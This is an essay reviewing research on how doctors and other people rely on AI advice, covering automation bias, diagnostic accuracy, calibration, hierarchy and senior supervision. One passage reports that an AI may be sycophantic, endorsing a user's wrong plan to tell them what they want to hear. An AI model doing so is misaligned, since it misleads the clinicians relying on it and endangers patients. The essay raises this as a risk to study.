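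Training in the use of AI may not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed such training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points on those cases.

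All the doctors in this trial received AI advice, so it compares faulty advice with correct advice and cannot show whether they would have done better with none. The trial was also small, but its result is consistent with an earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. The trial is a reason not to assume that a junior doctor on the ward can catch the AI's mistakes because they hold a certificate in AI use.

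### Advice that passes through a person

On a ward, the nurse and the patient's family would probably hear the AI's recommendation from a doctor. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment, run with one of Germany's largest savings banks, on how a human intermediary affects reliance on AI advice.

In one experiment, researchers built an AI that advised on investments in personal loans, then let a bank's advisers see its advice and make the final recommendation. The advisers changed the type of advice given but not its average quality. This is some evidence against the worry that people with the final say will make good AI advice worse by overruling it.

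The researchers then approached customers visiting a branch and gave them money to invest. Each customer judged the risk of the available loans and made initial choices, and the researchers then randomly assigned one of three kinds of advice:

- advice from the AI alone
- advice from a banker working with the AI
- advice from a banker working with the AI, with a label that mentioned only the banker

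Customers moved their final choices closer to the advice when it came from a banker working with the AI than when it came from the AI alone, and the difference was larger for riskier loans. Following the advice more closely left customers better off.

Customers followed the advice to a similar degree whether the label mentioned both the banker and the AI or only the banker. This counts against the explanation that they expected the two together to make fewer mistakes than either alone. Yang and colleagues also ran an online experiment, which suggested that the banker's involvement worked mainly by making people feel more comfortable with the advice.

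The banker therefore increased customers' reliance on the advice without making it more reliable. This helped because the advice was good and customers would otherwise have underused it. With bad advice, the same reassurance would have increased their losses. Similarly, a junior who passes on the AI's recommendation might make a nurse more willing to accept it, even if the junior has not checked it. The comparison is limited because the customers were investing money they had just received and nobody's life depended on the result.

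### MAI-DxO and generalist physicians

In October 2026 the journal *Science* published Microsoft's comparison of its AI system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes how the system chooses which questions to ask, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results come in. Earlier medical AI systems typically received all the information at once, which makes diagnosis much easier.

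Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the test in a preliminary version of *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They took 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and gave the doctor or AI system only two or three sentences about each case at the start. The doctor or system had to request all other information from a separate language model, which had the full case file and released a finding only in response to a specific request. If the published case did not include a requested test, this model invented a plausible result, so that a missing result would not reveal that the test was irrelevant. Another model graded the final diagnosis and counted it as correct if any inaccuracy would leave treatment largely unchanged.

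MAI-DxO has a single language model play five doctors with different jobs. For example, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another rejects expensive tests that would reveal little.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results. The second row covers a separate set of more typical emergency department cases.

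| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex journal cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| Emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

The preliminary version had reported that physicians scored 20% on the journal cases. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the 21 physicians were too few and had no access to textbooks, colleagues and other normal resources. The newer results address part of this objection. References raised the physicians' score by 14 percentage points, but MAI-DxO was still 47 points ahead. But the physicians still worked alone, and Microsoft did not test teams of specialists.

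These results strengthen the case for making AI advice available to a junior at night, and perhaps for requiring the junior to read it. They also cast doubt on the assumption that a doctor's unaided judgement is the safe default. It is harder to say whether the doctor should be able to overrule the AI, because that depends on which cases each gets wrong.

If an AI were right in 80 of 100 emergency cases and a doctor in 47, and their errors were unrelated, only the AI would be right in about 42 cases and only the doctor in about nine. Suppose the doctor correctly overruled the AI in five of those nine cases. The number of right diagnoses would rise from 80 to 83 if the doctor also wrongly overruled it in two of the 42, but would fall to 74 if the doctor did so in 11. Cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for doctors too, so there might be fewer than nine in which only the doctor is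 right.

Doctors don't automatically benefit from access to an AI that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. Those with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only conventional resources, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. A hospital could respond by training doctors to use the AI better or by giving the AI more authority, but the trial doesn't show which would work.

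The MAI-DxO comparison also measures diagnosis, which is only part of the decision about the clot-dissolving drug. The junior already suspects a clot, and the remaining question is whether to risk a fatal bleed without a scan to confirm the clot. In the simulation, MAI-DxO could order any test and got an answer to every specific question, but the woman's notes would not answer them all.

EconoTimes adds that the simulations did not measure treatment quality or patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The study would show whether MAI-DxO's accuracy carries over to real patients, but not who should decide when it and a physician disagree.

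### What changes calibration

#### Stated confidence

An AI can state how likely it is to be right, which ought to help people decide when to follow it. Ma and colleagues describe the results of earlier experiments on this as mixed at best and suggest two reasons: people often misjudge their own chance of being right, and some designs tell people to doubt the AI whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold, even if they are less likely to be right than the AI. For instance, a junior who is 55% likely to be right should usually prefer the answer of an AI that is 65% likely to be right, even though 65% may seem low.

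Ma and colleagues asked participants to predict from a person's job and background whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each case, they estimated how likely the participant and the AI each were to be right. To estimate the participant's chance, they built a simple model of how that participant made decisions, applied it to similar cases with known answers and counted how often the model was right. Some versions of the system displayed both estimates, while others steered people less openly, for example by encouraging independent thought when the participant was more likely than the AI to be right.

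In an experiment with 293 people, all the alternative displays led to more appropriate reliance than showing the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong. Team performance also improved. But participants' impressions of the system hardly differed between displays, so asking doctors which display they prefer may be a poor way to choose one.

The method needs many similar cases with known answers. There are plenty for incomes, but a hospital will have few records of how one junior judges clots after surgery. The hospital could perhaps use the average record of juniors at the same stage, though this would treat the best and worst alike.

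Better calibration of trust may also do little to improve the final decision. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who concluded that calibrating trust was not enough to improve decisions. A junior who knows when the AI is likely to be wrong may still not have a better answer.

#### Explanations and involvement

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help people spot bad advice by exposing bad reasons. They showed some clinicians which parts of a chest X-ray had influenced the AI's prediction. With the biased model, these images often marked irrelevant areas, which could have warned the clinicians. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 percentage points, compared with 11.3 without explanations, and the difference was not statistically significant.

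Explanations can also increase trust without being informative. Ma and colleagues cite research by Eiband and colleagues, who found that people trusted a system about as much when its explanations contained no useful information as when they were real. A confident paragraph beneath the AI's recommendation might therefore reassure the junior even if it told them nothing useful.

He et al. studied a more active form of checking. In a simulation, 248 participants used AI agents for six everyday tasks with different levels of risk, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, and the researchers varied how much participants were involved in each stage.

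Participation helped people repair poor plans and fix errors as the agent worked, so it could improve the results. It did not make their trust better calibrated, apparently because the agents' wrong plans looked plausible. It also took more mental effort and lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and participants sometimes made a plan worse. A hospital that requires a junior to approve each step of the AI's treatment plan may therefore catch some errors, but it shouldn't assume that the junior can tell which plans to distrust.

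#### Feedback about errors

People need some feedback on an AI's performance to learn when to trust it, but they may draw the wrong conclusions from it. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 611 people played a farmer predicting how much water two fictional crops would need. Participants had a useful rule of thumb for one crop but had to work out their own method for the other, which was harder. They could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI.

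For some participants, the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops. For others, it made systematic errors on one crop. The two tasks were unrelated, so these errors gave no information about the AI's reliability on the other crop.

Participants nevertheless treated them as connected. When the AI made errors on the hard crop, they delegated fewer predictions about the easy crop, even though its predictions there were still the best available. When it made errors on the easy crop, they delegated more predictions about the hard one, possibly because the contrast made the AI look like a specialist.

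A junior who sees the AI miss a rare disease might likewise stop taking its advice about clots. This wouldn't always be a mistake, because a real AI's errors in one area can be a sign of a fault that affects others, such as poor data from a particular group of patients. The experiment ruled this out by design. To help the junior decide when to rely on the AI, the hospital would have to report its record separately for each kind of decision and say whether its known faults are likely to affect other kinds.

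On the easy crop, participants who were more accurate than the faulty AI delegated less to it, as they should. On the hard crop, people at every level of performance delegated less when the AI made errors, even though it still outperformed nearly all of them. They knew that the AI was imperfect but seemed not to realize how much worse they performed.

#### Time pressure

The pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* left open whether time pressure makes people adopt more of an AI's errors. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) reports more alarming results under a tight time limit. Baker, Hinton and colleagues had 17 people watch a virtual landscape from a drone and classify objects as targets or non-targets within 2.5 seconds. The colour of a marker showed the AI's opinion.

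One AI gave its opinion instantly, while the other was slower but more accurate. When the AI was right, participants were right 87.1% of the time with the fast one and 90.3% with the slow one. When the AI was wrong, these figures fell to 50.2% and 61.1%.

Baker and colleagues argue that the delay let people form their own impression before the AI's opinion arrived. But the two AIs differed in accuracy as well as speed, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of timing. If participants noticed that the slow AI was more accurate, they had more reason to follow it, which should have made its errors more damaging. That makes the timing explanation somewhat more credible, but the experiment had only 17 participants.

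Even if it is right, it may not apply to the ward. The junior has minutes to think, which is plenty of time to form an impression before opening the AI's recommendation. The hospital could test whether showing the recommendation after a short delay helps, but it would have to exempt cases where waiting is dangerous.

### Which effects replicate

The most consistent finding is that wrong advice harms decisions. Experiments found this harm among radiologists, hospital clinicians and drone operators, in tasks lasting seconds and tasks lasting many minutes. The size of the harm varies a great deal, so a hospital cannot apply a figure from one of these experiments to its own night staff.

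Researchers have also repeatedly found the opposite tendency. Erlei and colleagues trace it to Dietvorst and colleagues, who showed that people overreact to an algorithm's errors and go back to less accurate human forecasts. Erlei and colleagues describe this pattern as remarkably resilient, but note that people sometimes prefer algorithms for tasks that seem objective. The same person can be harmed by following wrong advice and still show this tendency. A junior might follow the AI's error on Monday because nothing about it looked suspicious, then ignore its correct advice on Tuesday because of that error.

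The proposed remedies have a weaker record. Explanations have reduced over-reliance in some settings and under-reliance in others, but with little consistency, according to He and colleagues. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor stated confidence had a significant overall effect on how well people and AI did together. Estimates of how accurate the person and the AI each are, which Ma and colleagues tested, look more promising, but the evidence comes from one online experiment about incomes.

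### Choosing how to decide

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* argues that experiments on calibration examine too narrow a choice. Its main example is a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog with a storm approaching. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury.

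The hiker was right to trust the AI about which path was shorter, but could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone more experienced. A calibration study would record that the hiker followed correct advice, but not that these alternatives existed.

The paper draws on Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit's account of how people choose how to make a decision. The strategies they describe include following a rule, relying on a presumption, taking a small step and delegating, for example to an AI. Instead of delegating to an AI, the hospital could make a rule against giving the clot-dissolving drug within two weeks of surgery, or the junior could take a small step by giving the woman oxygen and fluids and reassessing her five minutes later.

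Calibration also requires a standard for judging whether advice is correct. The paper argues that such a standard exists in a "small world", where the possible options, goals and outcomes are known. In a "large world", some of these are unknown or unknowable. An AI may also change what its user wants, which changes the standard for its advice. Even after the woman on the ward has recovered or died, nobody will know for certain what would have happened under the other treatment.

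The paper argues that decision theory can define good reliance precisely, but only after somebody has settled the options and goals, which is often the hardest part of the decision. It cites work by Guo and colleagues that does this by assuming known values and ideal reasoning.

A more basic reply is that anyone deciding whether to delegate must still judge how reliable the delegate is. The junior can't sensibly choose between phoning the consultant and following the AI without some idea of how often each is wrong. The paper allows for this reply, since it describes calibration as a way to judge whether a delegate deserves the task and says that trust is relevant.

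The critique is therefore best read as an objection to the scope of the experiments. That objection is persuasive, because participants could usually accept or reject an AI's advice but could not postpone the decision until a senior was free. Erlei and colleagues came closer to offering that option by letting participants choose before each prediction whether to make it themselves or delegate it, but participants could delegate only to the AI.

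An experiment closer to ward conditions would let doctors decide alone, follow the AI, or call a senior who might take ten minutes to answer or might not answer at all. Researchers could vary the AI's reliability and the senior's response time separately to test whether doctors who trust the AI more stop calling seniors too soon. The standard design cannot test this because it does not include a senior to call.

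## Studies of rank and deference in teams

A junior who reaches the consultant by phone may still not tell them something important. Suppose the consultant, half awake, forgets that the woman had surgery ten days ago and orders the clot-dissolving drug. The junior remembers the surgery but assumes the consultant has allowed for it, and doesn't like to ask.

An authority gradient is a gap in rank, experience or ability that impedes communication between colleagues. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) traces the term to a 1992 aviation paper by Alkov and colleagues, and describes two ways a steep gradient leads to errors. A senior may overestimate what a junior knows and give instructions that are too vague, or a junior may keep quiet about a concern.

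### Objecting to a senior

Simulations let researchers test whether trainees will object to a plainly wrong order. In *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013), a supervisor told anaesthesia trainees to give blood to a patient who had refused transfusions under any circumstances for religious reasons. Most trainees complied, and most did not question the order, including in teams that the researchers had set up to be less hierarchical. The patient's refusal was explicit, so a lack of information cannot explain the result. An AI adviser that only repeated the refusal might therefore have changed little.

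Trainees who do speak up may do so indirectly. *Facing hierarchy* studied eight obstetrics trainees in a simulation where their supervisor's error endangered a mother and her fetus. Their strategies included simply reporting clinical information and presenting the facts in a way meant to sway the supervisor. On the ward, a junior using the first strategy might say "Her surgery was ten days ago", and one using the second might say "With surgery that recent, I'd expect her to bleed". A sleepy consultant could easily miss the point of the first remark.

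People have reasons besides fear for being indirect with a senior colleague. *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm* describes a simulation in which a team leader made poor decisions and low-ranking members were reluctant to challenge the leader openly. The reason they gave most often was that the patient was awake and could hear.

Raising a concern once may not be enough. *Finding your voice* (Frame, 2018) describes a scenario in which a doctor tells a senior colleague that a child with chickenpox may be developing a dangerous complication. The senior colleague says to send the child home, and the child dies that night.

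Training can help people challenge those above them. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) found that trainees taught specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than those given only general teamwork training.

### Whether an AI helps a junior to disagree

An AI adviser might make it easier for a junior to object to a senior's decision, because "The AI has flagged a high risk of bleeding" sounds less presumptuous than "I think you're wrong". But the AI might also become another authority that the junior doesn't dare to contradict.

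Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested whether AI could support a lone junior. They formed 24 online groups of four, randomly assigning three people in each to be seniors and one to be the junior. The groups made business decisions, such as whom to promote, and the researchers gave the junior a reason to prefer a riskier option than the seniors did. Juniors believed their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation.

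Each group made one decision without AI and another with one of two kinds of AI support. In some groups, the AI periodically posted its own counterarguments to the majority view. In others, the junior could also send the AI private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. Only the junior knew about this.

Groups chose the seniors' preferred option about 80% of the time. Juniors felt less marginalised and more satisfied when the AI made its own counterarguments, but they felt less safe to disagree when it relayed their objections. On a seven-point scale of how safe they felt, they averaged 3.17 with the AI relaying their views and 4.25 without AI. Several had expected their opinion to carry more weight coming from the AI, but the seniors disregarded it. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group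 Decision-Making* (2026), a follow-up paper, points out that the message lost value because the junior's authorship was hidden and people took it for the AI's.

The AI in this experiment had no special expertise and asked gentle questions at fixed intervals, and the decisions had no right answer. A consultant might find a medical AI with a good record harder to ignore. The juniors were also outnumbered three to one, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of rank from that of being in a minority.

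Some evidence from intensive care is more encouraging. Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, observed 180 doctors and nurses working with an AI in a simulated unit. In higher-performing teams, getting information from the AI was associated with more speaking up and more new hypotheses, while getting it from human colleagues was associated with less of both. But the researchers did not assign teams to consult the AI, so good teams may have been better both at using it and at speaking up.

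An AI also can't support a junior's objection if nobody asks it the right question. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* warns that people who work with AI tend to keep exchanges brief and task-focused, so they may never get information that the AI has.

### Who follows the AI

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) compared junior and senior doctors in a simulated ward. Each of 38 intensive care doctors assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of two treatments. They then saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had written them and made two of the six dangerous.

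The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, and 29% of the safe ones, if a machine were about to carry them out. Juniors, who had less than five years' experience in intensive care, did not differ significantly from seniors in how often they stopped unsafe advice. But juniors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, and seniors 28%. Juniors either stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe recommendations, and seniors 91%.

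Juniors therefore did as well as seniors partly because they could ask for help. But asking took no effort in the simulation, and counting an escalation as a success assumes that a senior would have answered and rejected the AI's advice. Festor and colleagues suggest that juniors might need access to senior advice in order to use some AI tools. Under that rule, a junior on the ward couldn't use those tools when the consultant didn't answer.

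Unsafe advice also made doctors more likely to ask for a second opinion, from 40% of cases before they saw the AI's recommendation to 57% after they saw an unsafe one. An AI might therefore increase calls to the consultant only when its advice is obviously wrong.

Festor and colleagues also had a nurse, played by a researcher, try to talk each doctor into accepting one of the unsafe recommendations. Only two doctors, both juniors, changed their minds and let it go ahead. Two cases are too few to show that juniors are easier to persuade, but they do show that a colleague can add to an AI's influence.

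Diagnosis studies show more clearly that seniors resist AI advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after seeing an AI's answer. The table covers the 499 cases in which the clinician and the AI initially disagreed. Residents are doctors training as specialists.

| Rank | Accepted the AI's answer | Final diagnosis right after rejecting it |
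|---|---|---|
| Professors | 66% | 42% (11 of 26) |
| Senior residents | 84% | 47% (14 of 30) |
| Junior residents | 80% | 17% (8 of 48) |

Professors rejected the AI's answer about twice as often as residents did, but more than half of the professors' rejections ended in a wrong diagnosis. Clinicians of any rank who accepted the AI's answer were right 96% of the time. With an AI this accurate, letting only the most senior person overrule it would still have produced many bad overrides, though junior residents' overrides were much worse.

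*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports on the use of AI in assessing Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. Correct AI suggestions were more likely to help non-experts than experts fix a wrong decision. Experts were more likely to abandon a right decision even though the AI agreed with it.

Juniors can also follow an AI against their own judgement. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology trainees classified breast images and recommended what to do next, using AI risk estimates that were sometimes misleading. In 19.4% of the cases that they classified correctly despite a misleading estimate, they still changed their recommendation to fit the estimate. A junior who correctly judges that the woman on the ward is likely to bleed might likewise give the drug because the AI recommends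 it.

These studies suggest that juniors can come to treat an AI as an authority, while seniors remain free to dismiss it. If so, the AI would help least when a junior is right and the consultant is wrong. But professors differ from residents in experience as well as rank, so rank alone may not explain how differently they respond. Lee and colleagues did assign rank at random, but they studied business decisions. An experiment could test this by giving a junior doctor a correct AI recommendation and a mistaken order from a consultant, then recording whether the junior objects and whether the consultant listens.

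### When a colleague and the AI agree

On a ward, a junior doctor may get advice from both a consultant and an AI. Smith and van Wagoner's *Navigating AI Convergence in Human–Artificial Intelligence Teams* examined how people respond to two advisers. "AI convergence" is their term for a person making the same decision as the AI, whether or not that decision is right.

The study included four experiments with about 1,100 people in total. In three, participants played a security officer who compared two photographs and decided whether to let someone into a building. In the fourth, people with hiring experience chose which job applicants to interview. The last two experiments added advice from a fictional colleague who agreed with the AI half the time.

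The colleague's agreement with the AI had the largest effect. Judging by the published averages, participants in the third experiment matched the AI about 87% of the time when Sam, the colleague, agreed with it and 49% when Sam disagreed. In the hiring experiment, the figures were about 78% and 50%. Participants therefore sided with each adviser about equally often when the two disagreed. This gives some hope that an AI could counterbalance a mistaken colleague, but Sam, unlike a consultant, had no authority over the people being advised.

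Smith and van Wagoner also let some participants choose whether to see the advice, while others had to see it. The table shows how having this choice changed the odds of matching the AI (the chance of matching it divided by the chance of not matching it).

| Experiment | Overall change in odds | Change after adjusting for people who declined to look |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Faces | −37% | +51% |
| 2. Faces | −30% | +40% |
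| 3. Faces, with a colleague | +11% (not significant) | +52% |
| 4. Hiring, with a colleague | −33% | −30% |

Smith and van Wagoner conclude that people are more likely to accept advice they have chosen to see. The hiring experiment doesn't support this, and the results of the other three have another explanation. People may ask for advice mainly when they are unsure, and unsure people are easier to persuade. The adjustment compares people who asked for advice with everyone who had to see it, including people who were already confident.

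The overall change is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to make an AI optional. In three of the four experiments, people given the choice matched the AI less often. This would help if the AI were often wrong, but do harm if it were better than the juniors.

### Quiz teams with two AI agents

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied teams with two AI advisers. Twenty-three experienced quiz players formed nine teams and played 24 matches. Before playing, each team picked two AI agents from a pool of 16. The players knew the agents only by nicknames and had to learn from experience which were good.

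On some questions, any human or AI could buzz in and answer for the team, and a wrong answer barred the team from answering that question again. An AI that could buzz therefore had decision authority. Teams could remove this authority by muting the AI, but they could still see its suggestions on later questions.

Teams muted an AI less when it had recently been accurate, and more on topics such as music, where AIs tended to perform poorly. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the best time, and 73% came too late, often after the AI had lost points for the team. A hospital that waited for visible mistakes before withdrawing an AI's authority would similarly act only after patients had been harmed.

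On other questions, the humans first agreed on an answer without help, then saw each AI's answer, confidence and explanation before giving a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI was right 59.4% of the time. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, slightly better than the 77.6% a team would have scored by always picking the better of its two AIs' answers. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best, so the teams' behaviour is more informative than the exact scores.

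When both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams switched 82% of the time. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched 45% of the time, even if one of them was right. Overall, teams rarely misused the advice. They failed to adopt an available right answer in 3.9% of cases and abandoned their own right answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. But these rates depended heavily on whether an AI supported the team's first answer:

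| Team's first answer | Support from the AIs | Team's mistake | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | One AI agreed, the other was right | Did not adopt the right answer | 64.5% of 31 cases |
| Wrong | Neither agreed with the team | Did not adopt an available right answer | 2.0% of 967 cases |
| Right | At least one agreed | Switched to a wrong answer | 0.5% of 604 cases |
| Right | Neither agreed with the team | Switched to a wrong answer | 12.9% of 62 cases |

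The 64.5% represents only 20 cases, but it is far higher than the 2.0%. People who were wrong usually stayed wrong when one AI agreed with them, even though the other AI had given them the right answer. A second AI adviser on the ward might therefore not correct a junior's mistake, because the junior could believe whichever AI agreed with them.

### When agreement is poor evidence

When teams in the quiz revised an answer by adopting one that both AIs had given, they were right 100% of the time. Gor and colleagues calculated this figure after excluding cases in which the team and both AIs were all wrong, so it does not measure how often two AIs agree on a wrong answer when the team has no right answer of its own.

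The value of agreement between AIs depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two AIs each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time.

| Relation between their errors | Both right | Both wrong | They agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 64% | 4% | 68% | 94% |
| Mostly shared | 75% | 15% | 90% | 83% |
| Identical | 80% | 20% | 100% | 80% |

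When two AIs agree, the chance of a right answer rises from 80% to 94% if their errors are unrelated, but the second AI adds nothing if their errors are identical. Agreement is therefore the weakest evidence when it comes from the AIs that agree most often, although a junior might find their constant agreement reassuring.

Agreement is also more informative when there are many possible answers. If the AIs' errors were unrelated and each AI picked its wrong answers at random from ten options, they would be right more than 99% of the time when they agreed. Agreement may therefore be better evidence in the quiz, where each question has many possible wrong answers, than on the ward, where the choice is whether or not to give the clot-dissolving drug.

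Two AIs are likely to share errors if they run on the same underlying model or learned from similar data. They can also do so because they read the same notes. If nobody recorded the woman's blood-thinning tablets, both may underestimate her risk of bleeding. A hospital could test two systems on the same past cases and count how often both are wrong, which their separate accuracy scores would not show.

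People can share errors with an AI too. If the junior reads the AI's recommendation before phoning the consultant and then describes the case in a way that supports it, the consultant's agreement partly reflects the AI's influence. The quiz teams reduced this problem by settling on their own answer first.

### An AI that defers to its user

The AI can also echo the junior doctor. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an AI may be less likely to challenge or reject a request because of sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and a bias towards following instructions. This places the AI below the user in the authority gradient, so it may not contradict even a junior doctor.

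Suppose, for illustration, that the junior's plan is right 75% of the time and the AI endorses 95% of right plans. If the AI endorses only 20% of wrong plans, its endorsement raises the chance that the plan is right to about 93%. If it endorses 80% of wrong plans, the chance rises only to about 78%. The junior sees the same endorsement in both cases and may tell the consultant that the AI agrees.

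The junior could reduce the risk by asking "What would you do for this patient?" before mentioning a plan. A hospital could go further and have the AI give its recommendation from the notes alone, although notes the junior wrote might still reveal what the junior thinks.

An AI can also defer to another AI. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams of AI agents write business reports about 43 laptops. For each laptop, one report came from a team whose manager could send work back for revision and one from a team with no manager. The teams without a manager wrote clearer and more useful reports, and the researchers attributed the difference to the revisions. They conclude that a manager's authority improves the work when the manager can verify it, but makes the work worse when the manager can only give feedback. By the same reasoning, a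 consultant who hasn't seen the patient could make a good AI recommendation worse by asking for changes, if the AI simply complies.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend steeper authority gradients for tasks that people cannot undo. This makes sense as a limit on what an AI may do, since a hospital can't take back a clot-dissolving drug. But a steep gradient also discourages objections. The hospital would need to forbid the AI to order the drug but still make sure it objects to a dangerous order from the consultant.

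### Routines for overruling the AI

*When Should Your Team Override AI?* (Atanassova, Khan and Khan, 2026) proposes a five-stage routine for teams to decide when to overrule an AI: co-sensing, co-framing, co-deciding, action and feedback, and trust reconfiguration. It also recommends tracking the "override rate", the share of the AI's recommendations that the team reverses, and "override accuracy", how often those reversals are correct.

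In the ear study, the professors rejected the AI's answer more often than the residents did. Their overrides were more accurate than the junior residents', but still wrong more often than right. A team needs to measure both rejection rate and override accuracy, because a high rejection rate alone could reflect either better judgment or stubbornness.

Even together, the two measures miss the AI errors that nobody overrules. A team that correctly reversed only one recommendation in a year would have perfect override accuracy, however many bad recommendations it had followed. To catch these errors, the hospital would also need to review a sample of the recommendations that staff accepted.

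Atanassova and colleagues illustrate the routine with credit scoring and a customer service assistant. Its five stages would be hard to complete beside a patient who needs a decision within minutes. The ward could instead review the night's decisions the next day, and hear what the junior thought before hearing the consultant's opinion. Otherwise, a junior who kept quiet on the phone about the recent surgery might do so again.

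## Hospital studies of senior doctors present or on call

In hospitals, a doctor's authority depended on trust and availability long before there were AI advisers. Seniors allow the trainees they trust to do more alone, and a specialist often covers the night from home. Because hospitals can randomise their rotas, researchers can measure how patients fare when a senior is nearer or further away.

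### Specialists on site or on the phone

Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2013), in *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*, compared two ways of staffing a 24-bed unit in Philadelphia at night. For a year, they randomly assigned each week to one of the two arrangements. In some weeks, an intensive care specialist stayed in the unit from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. and took responsibility for all the patients. In the other weeks, the daytime specialists remained responsible overnight and took calls from home. Three residents worked in the unit every night under both arrangements.

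Kerlin and colleagues analysed 1,598 patients according to the cover on their first night. The main outcome was how soon patients left the unit. The discharge rate with a specialist on site was 0.98 times the rate with specialists on the phone, and a figure above 1 would have meant that patients left sooner. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 0.88 to 1.09. The other outcomes were similar:

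| Outcome | Specialist on site | Specialist on the phone | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in the unit | 19% | 18% | 1.07 (0.90 to 1.28) |
| Died in hospital | 25% | 23% | 1.08 (0.93 to 1.25) |
| Went home from hospital | 39% | 40% | 0.95 (0.85 to 1.07) |
| Returned to the unit within 48 hours | 5% | 3% | 1.56 (0.84 to 2.89) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Having a specialist on site also did not clearly help the sickest patients or those who arrived when the residents were least experienced.

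About 18 in 100 patients died in the unit when a specialist was available by phone. At that rate, the trial's interval runs from roughly two fewer to five more deaths per 100 with a specialist on site, which includes effects large enough to matter to a hospital. A large benefit looks unlikely in this unit, but a small one remains possible.

The unit also had unusually strong phone cover. Residents had to discuss every new admission and critical event within an hour with a specialist or a fellow (a doctor in advanced specialist training), so they didn't have to judge whether a case justified waking someone. The specialists at home received a median of two calls a night, as did the fellows. The same phone cover might produce worse results in a hospital where junior doctors decide whether to call.

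Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018) tested closer daytime supervision in *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*. Their trial ran for nine months at a large academic hospital and involved 22 attending physicians, the American equivalent of consultants. Each attending worked under both arrangements in random order, so differences between attendings should largely cancel out. Under increased supervision, the attending joined the residents' morning rounds on patients already in hospital. Under standard supervision, according to a summary of the trial, the attending supervised new admissions directly but discussed the other patients with the residents later in the day.

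Across 1,259 patients, the medical error rate was 91.1 per 1,000 patient-days when attendings joined rounds (95% confidence interval 76.9 to 104.0) and 107.6 when they did not (85.8 to 133.7). This 15% difference could easily be due to chance.

When an attending joined rounds, first-year residents spoke for 55 minutes rather than 64, and the share of more senior residents who felt autonomous fell from 97% to 58%. Attendings rated the quality of care higher when they joined rounds, but the error rate did not clearly change, so seniors' impressions may be a poor guide to how much their presence helps.

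Both trials compared degrees of availability. Kerlin's specialists could be reached by phone when they were not in the unit, and Finn's attendings were available even when they did not join rounds. Neither trial gives any reason to think that a junior who cannot reach a senior doctor would do as well.

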